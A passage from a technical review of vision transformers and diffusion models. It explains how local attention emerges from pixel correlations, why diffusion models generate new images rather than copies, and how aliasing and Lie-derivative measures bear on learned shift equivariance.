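Positional attention is also only part of what trained ViTs do. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content in a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and in DINOv2. The method averages the tokens at each position over 5,000 ImageNet images and subtracts the overall average, which leaves the part that depends on position alone. The rest of each token counts as content. In both models, attention depended most on how one token's content related to another's, and next on combinations of content and position. Some heads specialised in relations between positions, and the theory of Jelassi and colleagues describes these heads best.

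The same analysis tracked position information through the layers. In the early layers, a linear classifier could determine a patch's location from its token almost perfectly. In the deepest layers, it was right about 20% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. In the ViT trained with labels, the position part was reduced to little more than a single curve by the middle layers, so much of the two-dimensional layout was gone. In DINOv2, it remained a two-dimensional sheet through more of the layers.

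*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a related change in a DINO model. Position information took up many dimensions in the early layers, enough to locate each patch precisely, but took up only about two in the final layers. The paper compares this to switching from a separate marker for each place to a pair of coordinates.

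## Why attention becomes local

A ViT's heads can attend to any patch in the image. With enough data, some still learn to attend mostly to neighbouring patches, and much of the reason seems to be how pixels in photographs correlate.

### Attention distance

Attention distance is the average distance in the image between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. If token *i* gives token *j* the attention weight $S_{ij}$, and the centres of their patches are at $r_i$ and $r_j$, then

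$$d_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,\lVert r_i - r_j \rVert .$$

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of a patch's attention to the patch itself and 0.3 to one four patches away. If patches are 16 pixels wide, the second patch is 64 pixels away, so the attention distance is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.2 pixels. Averaging over all patches and many images gives one number per head. That number would be about 117 pixels for a head that attended equally to every patch of a 14 by 14 grid, and about 17 pixels for one that attended equally to the 3 by 3 block centered on each patch.

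Very different attention patterns can have the same average distance. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on the patch itself and 0.1 on a patch twelve places away also has an average distance of 19.2 pixels, although it puts no weight on the neighbouring patches. The measure covers only the attention step. Skip connections, which add each step's input back to its output, let a token keep information about its own patch even if every head attends elsewhere.

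### Local heads and pre-training data

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four ViTs (B/32, B/16, L/16 and H/14) with two ResNets. The researchers measured attention distance in the two lowest and two highest layers, using 5,000 images. After pre-training on JFT-300M, some heads in the lowest layers attended over short distances and others over long ones. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally.

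When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet-1k alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and both models were much less accurate. The researchers suggest that using local information early may be important for strong performance.

This is only a correlation, since a shortage of data could both prevent local heads from forming and lower accuracy for other reasons. Local heads also don't necessarily require hundreds of millions of images. The early layers of Nguyen and colleagues' pixel transformers became local too, and those models trained on far smaller datasets. As with the crossover in accuracy, the amount of data needed probably depends on the training recipe.

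Local heads seem to compute something similar to early convolutional layers. Raghu and colleagues used an index that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. They grouped the heads in a ViT's first layer from most local to most global and compared each group with the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity to the ResNet was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as attention distance rose.

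The rest of the ViT differs more from the ResNet. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of the ViT's. The region of the image that affects a feature grew gradually through the ResNet's layers, but in the ViT it became much more global about halfway through. Even so, a token in the ViT's last layer resembled its own patch of the image more than any other, except that tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Skip connections help explain how this resemblance survives so many layers of global attention. When the researchers removed the skip connections from a single middle layer and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 4%.

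### Local attention in image generators

Transformers that generate images also develop local attention, and researchers have tested what happens when they impose it on these models. Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a network called a denoiser learns to recover a photograph from a copy mixed with random noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the U-Net with a design close to a ViT.

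An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, trained DiTs on sets of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with one token per pixel. With 10 images, all output tokens drew on much the same combination of input tokens. As the number of images grew, each token's attention concentrated on the pixels around it. The attention maps hardly changed between input images, so attention in these models depended mainly on position.

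They then forced the first six of twelve layers to attend only within windows, from 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer to 13 by 13 in the sixth. They measured overfitting as the gap between how well each model denoised its training images and how well it denoised new ones. The windows narrowed this gap on all six datasets, for two model sizes and for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images. With 10,000 images, the generated pictures also became statistically more similar to real ones. With 100,000, the pictures were about as good as those generated without windows, or slightly worse.

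This is stronger evidence than a correlation between local heads and accuracy, because only the attention windows changed. Built-in locality helped when data were scarce, but it helped little once the model had enough images to learn locality itself. Their results also complicate the usual view of convolution, because with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, an ordinary DiT overfitted less than a U-Net that used the same amount of computation, although the U-Net has far more locality built in.

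Attention in larger image generators is also mostly local. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion Without Self Attention* (2025) separates attention in trained diffusion models into a strong local part, which fades with distance, and a weak part spread over the whole image. It then replaces self-attention with blocks of convolutions at several scales that imitate this pattern.

### The best linear denoiser

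Denoising is simple enough that one can derive where the locality comes from. Let *x* be a list of pixel values with average zero, and let *C* be their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The denoiser receives *y* = *x* + *n*, where *n* is independent noise with variance *s*² in every pixel. A linear denoiser multiplies *y* by a matrix *W*, whose rows contain the weights that each output pixel gives to the input pixels. The best one minimises the expected squared error:

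$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wy - x \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *W* to zero gives

$$W\,\mathbb{E}[yy^T] = \mathbb{E}[xy^T].$$

Because the noise is independent of the image, $\mathbb{E}[yy^T] = C + s^2 I$ and $\mathbb{E}[xy^T] = C$. Therefore

$$W = C\,(C + s^2 I)^{-1}.$$

Engineers call this the Wiener filter. It contains no assumption about which pixels are neighbours, so any locality in *W* must come from *C*.

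Take two pixels with variance 1 and correlation *ρ*, and let *s*² = 1. Then

$$W = \frac{1}{4-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix} 2-\rho^2 & \rho \\ \rho & 2-\rho^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the correlation between the two pixels is 0.9, each output pixel is about 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times the other pixel's. If the correlation is 0.1, the weights are about 0.50 and 0.03. Averaging strongly correlated pixels removes noise because each is almost a second measurement of the same quantity, while an unrelated pixel would mostly add noise.

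The same weights also follow from splitting the two pixels into their average and their difference. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the image is 1.9 along the direction in which both pixels change together and 0.1 along the direction in which they change oppositely. The noise has variance 1 in both. The filter keeps 1.9/2.9 = 66% of the shared part and 0.1/1.1 = 9% of the difference. In general, the filter finds the independent patterns of variation in the data (the principal components) and multiplies each by

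$$\frac{\text{variance of the pattern}}{\text{variance of the pattern} + s^2}.$$

In natural photographs, the patterns with the most variance are smooth, so the filter keeps smooth structure and suppresses fine grain.

Correlations in real images fade gradually with distance. To see how the weights behave then, consider a long row of pixels in which the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.9² between pixels two apart, and so on. The filter's weights far from the ends of the row are:

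| | Same pixel | 1 away | 2 away | 4 away | 8 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Weight, *s*² = 0.1 | 0.586 | 0.152 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Weight, *s*² = 1 | 0.218 | 0.137 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Weight, *s*² = 10 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

The weights fall much faster than the correlations. A pixel eight places away has a correlation of 0.43, but when *s*² = 1 its weight is only 0.005, because the pixels in between already provide nearly all the information it could add. Local processing can therefore be best even when distant pixels are substantially correlated. More noise widens the filter, since the nearest pixels are then too unreliable on their own.

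The formula also suggests why attention was not local in the DiT trained on ten images. Ten images differ from their average by combinations of at most nine patterns, each of which covers the whole picture. A filter fitted to these images keeps only those patterns, and it has to use pixels from the whole picture to measure how much of each is present. The covariance shows correlation fading gradually with distance only when it is computed from many more images.

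The derivation explains why local attention is useful for denoising, but it only makes local attention plausible in a ViT trained to classify images. It assumes a linear filter, whereas a real transformer is nonlinear and its attention weights must be positive and sum to one. A classifier has to learn that neighbouring patches are useful context from a single label per image, which may be why local heads form late or not at all when labelled images are few.

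### Filling in hidden patches

Masked-image training, in which a model sees part of an image and predicts the rest, should reward local attention more directly than classification does. For example, hiding half of an image's 196 patches gives the model 98 targets to predict instead of a single label.

The row of pixels shows what such a task favours. Suppose one pixel is hidden and all the others are visible without noise. The best linear prediction is

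$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1}),$$

which for *ρ* = 0.9 gives each of the two neighbours a weight of about 0.497 and every other pixel exactly zero. If the neighbours are hidden too, the prediction uses the nearest visible pixel on each side. Hiding large connected areas would therefore push attention further out.

In the proof by Huang and colleagues, learning to fill in hidden patches leads each patch to attend to its own area. This result and the larger number of targets are good reasons to expect local heads to form from fewer images than labels would require, though they don't show how many fewer.

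### Why diffusion models don't copy their training images

The origin of locality has become a point of dispute in research on diffusion models, because locality seems to explain how they produce new images at all. For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training error. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is a weighted average of the training images $x_k$:

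$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_k w_k\,x_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert y - x_k\rVert^2/2s^2)}{\sum_m \exp(-\lVert y - x_m\rVert^2/2s^2)} .$$

As the noise decreases, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to *y*, so a model that used this formula could only reproduce its training images. It is also entirely non-local. If the training set consists of one image *a* and its negative −*a*, the formula becomes

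$$\hat{x}(y) = a\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{a \cdot y}{s^2}\right),$$

and every output pixel depends on all the input pixels through the dot product *a* · *y*, however far away they are. Since trained diffusion models do produce new images, they must depart from this optimum in some systematic way.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the departure to two built-in properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation equivariance. They derived the best possible denoiser under each restriction. A denoiser restricted only by equivariance can generate only shifted copies of training images. One restricted only by locality computes each pixel from a small window, so different parts of a new image can come from different training images, but each part must keep its original position. A denoiser with both restrictions assembles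 a mosaic of training patches taken from any position.

This denoiser is not trained, yet it predicted the particular images that trained convolutional networks generated from the same starting noise. The median *r*² was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best architecture on each of four datasets, where 1 means perfect agreement. On small photographs of faces, the version without equivariance predicted U-Nets better, with a median of 0.90. For U-Nets that also contained self-attention, the median on CIFAR-10 was only 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli took the theory's one important free setting, the window size at each noise level, from trained networks. The theory therefore shows what follows from locality but cannot explain the window sizes.

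*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi et al., 2026) extends this theory to models in which each token takes one of a few fixed values. On CIFAR-10 with eight values, the trained network and the formula agreed on the most likely value for 92.2% of tokens when the window was 3 by 3, and for 82.5% when it was 7 by 7. Larger windows have so many possible contents that 5,000 training images cover few of them. The researchers tested attention restricted to a window and left unrestricted attention to future work. Because they fixed the windows in advance, their results support the theory's account of what follows from locality but don't show how locality arises.

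### Locality from pixel correlations

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the training data rather than from convolution. On CIFAR-10, they compared the sensitivity fields of a U-Net without self-attention, a DiT and the Wiener filter. A sensitivity field shows how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. For a linear denoiser, it is one row of *W*. All three denoisers had fields of similar shape, wide at high noise and narrow at low noise, as in the row of pixels above. The DiT's self-attention could have used the entire image, so convolution can't explain its narrow fields.

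Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, had found a similar agreement between architectures. They compared two convolutional denoisers and two transformers, DiT and U-ViT, with the exact optimal denoiser for CIFAR-10. All four were close to it at low and high noise and far from it in between, where they made visibly similar errors. In one of the convolutional networks, half of an output pixel's sensitivity came from a 3 by 3 window at very low noise and a 13 by 13 window at high noise.

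To test whether correlations cause the pattern, Lukoianov and colleagues altered them. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour:

$$\hat{x} = x + \gamma\, c\, m .$$

Here *m* is 1 on the letter and 0 elsewhere, *c* is a random colour for each image, and *γ* is the strength, either 0.1 or 0.5. The average image stays the same, but pixels at opposite ends of the letter now vary together. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity field at noise levels well below the strength of the added signal. Its small filters did not prevent this, because many layers of them together cover the whole image.

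Photographs of faces provide a natural version of the same experiment. In CelebA-HQ, every face is centred and the same size, so the two eyes are always in the same places and usually match. The sensitivity field of a pixel near one eye extended beyond its surroundings and followed such correlations across the face. Pixels elsewhere had differently shaped fields. Little in such images would make a network trained on them translation equivariant, which may also be why Kamb and Ganguli's non-equivariant theory was the better fit to U-Nets on faces.

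Finally, Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the fitted windows in the earlier theories with regions computed from the covariance. They measured how well each method predicted the outputs of a trained U-Net, averaged over 128 samples. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, gives these values of *r*²:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for the training set | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
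| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.303 | 0.795 | 0.283 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.301 |
| Regions from the covariance | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net with a different random start | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The covariance-based method predicted the U-Net's output best on all three datasets, with no settings fitted to a trained network. Adding translation equivariance to it did not help. The plain Wiener filter also did well, but on CIFAR-10 the claim that it beats all the earlier methods holds only for squared error, where it scored 0.032 against 0.049 for Niedoba and colleagues' method.

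As the last row shows, two U-Nets with different random starts agree far better with each other than with any of the formulas, especially on MNIST. Correlations between pairs of pixels therefore explain only part of what the networks have in common.

It is also odd that Kamb and Ganguli's method scores 0.303 on CIFAR-10 here, when they reported a median of about 0.94. The spread across samples was only 0.126, too small for a few very bad images to have pulled the average that far below the median. The two groups must have used different networks, sampling procedures or implementations, so the ranking in the table may not hold for the networks Kamb and Ganguli studied.

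### What the dispute leaves open

The two accounts agree that diffusion models generate new images because their denoisers are local, and Kamb and Ganguli's predictions don't depend on where that locality came from. There is good evidence that data determine the shape of the sensitivity fields, since the U-Net learned a W that its architecture does not favour and the DiT learned local fields without being required to by its architecture.

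But data cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact optimum is also a function of the data and is not local. Something in the network or its training must keep the network from reaching that optimum and leave it closer to the Wiener filter. Possible causes are limited capacity, limited training time and gradient descent's bias toward simple functions, all of which apply to transformers as well as convolutional networks. In the revised summary of their paper, from October 2025, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality but maintain that its main role is to capture locality already present in the data.

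The letter experiment is also limited because it added a correlation between distant pixels but left the correlations between neighbours in place. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would be a more complete test. The covariance, and therefore the best linear denoiser, would follow the shuffle, so each pixel's field would break up into scattered points. A transformer with single-pixel tokens and learned position embeddings should learn this scattered pattern as easily as the normal one, for the reason given earlier for classifiers. A U-Net probably would not, and how badly it failed would measure how much convolution contributes.

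Researchers have tested attention-based denoisers less than convolutional ones. Lukoianov and colleagues included a DiT in their comparison on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere they mainly used U-Nets without self-attention. They report that removing self-attention made little difference to performance. An and colleagues examined which patterns of change in a noisy image affect the output most, and found a clear difference between the architectures. The patterns were regular waves that followed the shapes in the picture for a U-Net trained on 100,000 images, but were sparse and looked random for a DiT. The results can both be right, because a sensitivity field describes one output pixel averaged over many inputs, while these patterns describe the whole output. Similar average fields therefore don't imply that a DiT and a U-Net compute the same thing.

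### Convolution-like filters in fully connected networks

For classifiers, correlations between pairs of pixels may not be enough to produce locality. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to distinguish artificial 28 by 28 pixel images of small random blobs from images of large ones. The image statistics were the same at every position, but the network had no built-in locality or weight sharing.

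The network reached over 98% accuracy. About half its neurons each developed weights concentrated in one small region, while the rest learned wave patterns covering the whole image. In larger networks, the small regions were spread over the whole image, and the weights in them closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Different neurons had learned nearly the same filter at different places, which approximates weight sharing.

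Ingrosso and Goldt measured concentration with the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

It is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels have equal weight.

They then repeated the training with a control dataset that had exactly the same covariances but was Gaussian, so it contained no structure beyond correlations between pairs of pixels. The control images looked blurry, because sharp edges depend on relations among more than two pixels. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. All the neurons learned waves, and the inverse participation ratio stayed near zero. Even with the original images, the network at first learned as if they were Gaussian, and its filters became local only later.

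Covariance alone produces locality in the linear denoiser but not in a classifier, because their tasks differ. When image statistics are the same everywhere, the principal components are waves that extend over the whole image. A denoiser has to output a value for each pixel, and adding up the waves with the right weights gives a filter centred on that pixel. A classifier outputs one label for the entire image, so its hidden neurons don't have to be tied to particular places. They can measure the waves directly unless the data contain local features, such as edges.

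Real photographs contain plenty of edges, so a ViT trained with labels also has this second source of locality. However, Ingrosso and Goldt used a lot of data to train networks that learned both locality and weight sharing from scratch. In their first experiment, they generated new images at every training step. The network whose filters they showed covering a 20 by 20 pixel image learned from a fixed set of 100,000 examples per pixel, or 40 million in total. A ViT should need far fewer because it already shares its weights across patches.

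### When local denoising fails

The more recent *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a local denoiser is good enough. It divides an image into a small patch *A*, a ring *B* around it, and everything else, *C*. The conditional mutual information, *I*(*A*; *C* | *B*), measures how much knowing *C* improves a prediction of *A* when *B* is already known. The paper proves that if this quantity falls exponentially as the ring gets wider, a denoiser that uses only *A* and *B* can be accurate.

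They also argue that there is a short period in between, partway through denoising, when every local denoiser must fail. An artificial example shows why. Suppose that all the pixels of a 28 by 28 image are +1 or all are −1, with equal probability, and that noise with standard deviation *s* hides them. The best guess is the sign of the average, and its chance of being right depends on how many pixels go into it:

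| Noise *s* | Using a 3 by 3 window | Using all 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 51.2% | 61.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 51.1% |

A denoiser that uses only a local window loses almost nothing when there is little noise, because the window is sufficient, or when the noise is extreme, because even the whole image is nearly useless. The rest of the image adds decisive information only at intermediate noise levels.

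Hu and colleagues looked for this effect in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They estimated the conditional mutual information at different noise levels and, separately, trained denoisers with windows of different sizes. Long-range information appeared at roughly the noise level where the denoisers with small windows failed. They suggest using small local networks for most of the denoising and a global one only around this noise level.

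In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect the failure of local denoising to the moment when a generated image's class becomes fixed. In a dataset of zebras and leopards, for example, the class is the species, and stripes in one place make stripes in a distant place more likely because both depend on it. While the species is still undecided, distant parts of the image have to be coordinated. Once the species is clear from any small region, those parts can develop separately.

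The researchers prove that the period in which local denoising fails must fall within the period in which the class is being decided. The proof assumes that knowing the class *S* always removes at least a fixed share *α* of the long-range information:

$$I(A; C \mid B, S) \le (1-\alpha)\, I(A; C \mid B).$$

In the example with +1 and −1, the sign is the class and removes all of it. The assumption is reasonable for species labels, but it can fail for labels that depend on combining distant regions, such as whether the number of objects is odd or even.

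The large-model evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer that generates images from text. Preventing distant image tokens from interacting changed the model's predictions less when the model also received a description of the image. This fits the theory, since the description supplies some of what the model would otherwise have to infer from distant patches. It also suggests that the weak global part of attention found in trained diffusion models would be most useful during the short period when the content of the image is still undecided.

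## Whether trained vision transformers respond consistently to shifts

Local attention does not make a model translation equivariant, since the model can still process the same pattern differently in different places. Testing for equivariance requires shifting images and comparing the outputs. Convolutional networks are the natural benchmark, but they are not exactly equivariant either. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that modern ones can give very different outputs when a pattern moves by a single pixel.

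### Aliasing

A layer that keeps every second value, starting with the first, reduces the striped row of pixels 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 to 0 0 0 0. If the stripes move by one pixel, it outputs 1 1 1 1. The fine stripes become a flat area whose brightness depends on where the stripes fall. This is an example of aliasing, in which taking too few samples to capture fine detail produces false coarse patterns.

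Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, argue that aliasing is the main reason why image networks are not equivariant. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, and the frequency *n* of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the image. With a sampling frequency of *f* samples across the image, waves slower than *f*/2 come out correctly. A faster wave gives the same samples as a slower one, whose frequency is

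$$\text{Alias}(n) = \begin{cases} n \bmod f & \text{if } (n \bmod f) < f/2 \\ (n \bmod f) - f & \text{if } (n \bmod f) > f/2. \end{cases}$$

With a sampling frequency of 8, a component of frequency 6 appears as 6 − 8 = −2, a wave with two cycles that runs the other way. If the sampled image then shifts by a distance *b*, this component effectively moves by

$$\frac{\text{Alias}(6)}{6}\,b = \frac{-2}{6}\,b = -\frac{b}{3},$$

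one third as far in the opposite direction. A shift by half a sample makes the error visible:

| | First four samples |
|---|---|
| Wave of frequency 6, not shifted | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Shift the wave to the right, then sample it | −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Sample the wave, then shift the samples to the right | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 |

If sampling were equivariant, the order of shifting and sampling would not matter, but here every sample has the wrong sign. Shifting by a whole number of samples avoids this problem. Gruver and colleagues prove that a wave of strength *H* and frequency *n* adds an amount proportional to *H*²(Alias(*n*) − *n*)² to the squared error, so waves whose frequency is low enough for the grid to represent add nothing.

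Convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their feature maps several times, and each reduction can cause aliasing. Their nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, also cause aliasing because they create new high frequencies. For example, squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, since cos²*a* = ½ + ½ cos 2*a*. Eight samples can represent the first wave but not the second. If the image moves by a whole number of pixels, the output of a nonlinear step alone moves by the same amount. But once a network has halved the resolution, moving the image by one pixel moves the feature map by half a position, and aliasing then affects how consistently the network responds to the shift.

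### Patches as coarse samples

Cutting an image into patches has the same effect. Projecting every 16 by 16 patch with the same weights is equivalent to sliding 16 by 16 filters over the whole image and keeping every 16th output in each direction. An image 224 pixels wide can contain waves with up to 112 cycles, but 14 tokens can represent only up to seven. If a filter's response varies faster than that, the tokens contain an aliased version of it. The projection is still equivariant to shifts by whole patches, but shifting the image by eight pixels changes what every token contains.

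The projection doesn't have to lose any information, so later layers could learn to compensate for the aliasing, but nothing in the design forces them to.

According to *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), patch projection and position embeddings break shift equivariance, whereas normalisation, self-attention over the whole image and the MLPs preserve it. The last three do so for shifts by whole tokens, but *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) shows that ordinary self-attention, normalisation and the nonlinear step in the MLPs break it for shifts by a fraction of a token.

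### The Lie derivative and local equivariance error

To measure equivariance, Gruver and colleagues shift the input by a tiny distance *t*, run the network, shift its output back and subtract the original output. Dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero gives the Lie derivative. If *T*ₜ stands for the shift,

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T_{-t}\,f(T_t\,x) - f(x)}{t}.$$

An equivariant function has a Lie derivative of zero, but a function that multiplies each pixel by its position, turning an image *x*(*u*) into *u* *x*(*u*), does not. If the image first moves right by *t*, the output is *u* *x*(*u* − *t*), and moving this back gives (*u* + *t*) *x*(*u*). The difference from the original output is *t* *x*(*u*), so the Lie derivative is *x*(*u*), which is nonzero wherever the image isn't black. A classifier outputs a list of class probabilities, which has no position to shift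 back, so its Lie derivative is the rate at which the probabilities change as the image moves.

The local equivariance error (LEE) is the squared length of the Lie derivative, divided by the number of outputs *d* and averaged over images:

$$\text{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x) \rVert^2}{d}.$$

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to determine how much each layer contributes. For two layers,

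$$\mathcal{L}(f_2 \circ f_1)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f_2)(f_1(x)) + J_2\,(\mathcal{L}f_1)(x),$$

where *J*₂ describes how strongly the second layer responds to small changes in its input. Suppose the first layer has an error of 3, and the second halves small changes and adds an error of −1. The total is then 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. For a deeper network, each layer's error passes through all the later layers in this way, and the results add up. Gruver and colleagues compare the sizes of the contributions, here 1.5 and 1, which can exceed the total because contributions may cancel.

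In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues examined, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear steps. In ViTs and Mixers (networks that use fully connected layers instead of attention to combine patches), the patch projection contributed the most, and the rest was spread evenly over normalisation, the MLPs and the steps that combine patches. In ResNet-50, each step's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the common cause, since convolution is designed only for shifts.

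### 410 pretrained classifiers

They then measured the LEE of 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-based models. More accurate models had a lower LEE. Among models with similar accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the other families, and many vision transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. The pattern also held for rotating and shearing images, and for two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels.

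Some of these models differ in only one or two respects, so they can be compared more closely. Blur-Pool, a layer that blurs feature maps before downsampling to prevent aliasing, reduced the error of ResNet-50. Gruver and colleagues say that larger models, more training data and better training recipes had a greater effect, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the improvement from a new recipe for ResNeXt-50 as "on par" with that from Blur-Pool. That recipe relied heavily on blending pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

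One proposed explanation for the similarity between vision transformers and convolutional networks is that both have components that cause aliasing, so convolutional networks start with less of an advantage than their design suggests. A large model with a good training recipe can then learn whatever consistency the augmented training images contain.

### Rotated digits

Gruver and colleagues also tested models on Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned by random angles between −180 and 180 degrees, where rotation symmetry is clearly desirable. They fine-tuned a masked autoencoder, a ViT pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images, for 100 passes over the dataset. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Six networks with built-in rotation symmetry had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%, and four of them did worse than the ViT.

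The best purpose-built network still made about 40% fewer errors than the ViT. The ViT was also pre-trained on photographs, so the test does not show that it learns rotation from as few images. And because the training digits appear at every angle, the ViT was not tested on unfamiliar angles. The result is good evidence that a ViT can learn a symmetry that its training images display fully. Hölzl and colleagues found built-in rotation equivariance most useful in a different situation, when datasets were small.

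### Why accurate models might have a lower error

The 410 models came from many research groups and differ in size, data, augmentation and length of training, so the correlation between accuracy and equivariance does not establish that either causes the other.

Confidence could explain part of the link between accuracy and lower sensitivity to shifts. In a classifier with two classes, a small change in the score behind a probability *p* changes the probability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* = 0.7 but 0.0099 when *p* = 0.99. The same small change in the score therefore changes the more confident model's output about 21 times less, and its squared error about 450 times less. If confidence were the whole explanation, accurate models should also be less sensitive to other changes in the image, but Gruver and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and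 sensitivity to stretching.

The effect of more training data is also hard to separate from that of augmentation. Random crops shift the image, so a model that trains longer on a larger dataset sees both more images and more shifts. LEE cannot show which of these made the model consistent.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, ran a smaller but better controlled comparison. They trained one ResNet18 and one ViT on ImageNet, with and without augmentation, and also tested untrained versions. They measured how much a network's final features changed when an image was shifted, relative to the difference between the features of two unrelated images. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts, and augmentation increased this invariance slightly. The ViT was a little more invariant than the ResNet throughout.

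The researchers conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. However, the untrained ViT was more invariant than the untrained ResNet, a difference that data cannot explain. The untrained ResNet was equivariant but not invariant, as expected of convolution.

They also measured how much ResNet18 gains from training on shifted images. Its accuracy was 63.5% without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30% of the image, and 70.1% with the usual random crops, which vary size as well as position. The gain from shifts suggests that convolution had not already made the classifier invariant to them, since shifted copies should then have added little.

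### Larger shifts and unfamiliar images

LEE measures errors under very small shifts. If the Lie derivative is exactly zero for every image, the function is equivariant to shifts of any size, but a small average error does not guarantee this, because small changes can accumulate as an object moves across the frame. Even the 10-pixel shifts used in some measures are smaller than a patch. A model that has learned to recognise cats separately in each common position could pass all these tests and still fail to recognise one in a corner.

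*Generalization to translation shifts* (2022) tested this more directly. It trained networks on CIFAR images placed in the centre of a 48 by 48 pixel frame, then had them classify images placed elsewhere in the frame. Data augmentation made the networks more robust to these shifts.

Learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found a higher equivariance error on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and the gap was larger for medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about the same for ViTs and convolutional networks, so convolution did not visibly reduce it. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* distinguishes fully invariant systems, which give the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partially invariant ones, which do so only for patterns similar to those in their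 training data. By this standard, both ViTs and convolutional networks are partially invariant.

### What LEE can miss

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, object that LEE requires an assumption about how hidden features should transform. Suppose a filter subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. If the image turns by 180 degrees, the filter's output turns too, but its sign also flips. Because this change is predictable, the filter is equivariant to half-turns, but a measure based on the assumption that the output only turns gives a large error. The researchers show that LEE fails to detect exact rotation equivariance in several networks for this reason.

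Their alternative compares the pattern of similarities between images before and after the transformation, without specifying how the features should change. Augmentation usually increased learned equivariance by this measure too. *SEIS* (2026), which scores equivariance and invariance separately, found that augmentation can strengthen both at once. In its tests, convolutional networks became less equivariant and more invariant in later layers, while transformers showed a different pattern.

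The objection affects the layer-by-layer breakdown more than the study of 410 classifiers. A classifier's final probabilities should stay the same when the image shifts or turns slightly, so testing them doesn't require guessing how they should change.

### Building in exact shift equivariance

A transformer can also be shift equivariant by design. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) use the image's content to choose where the patch grid starts. Their model scores every possible starting point in a way that does not depend on the order of the patches, then keeps the one with the highest score.

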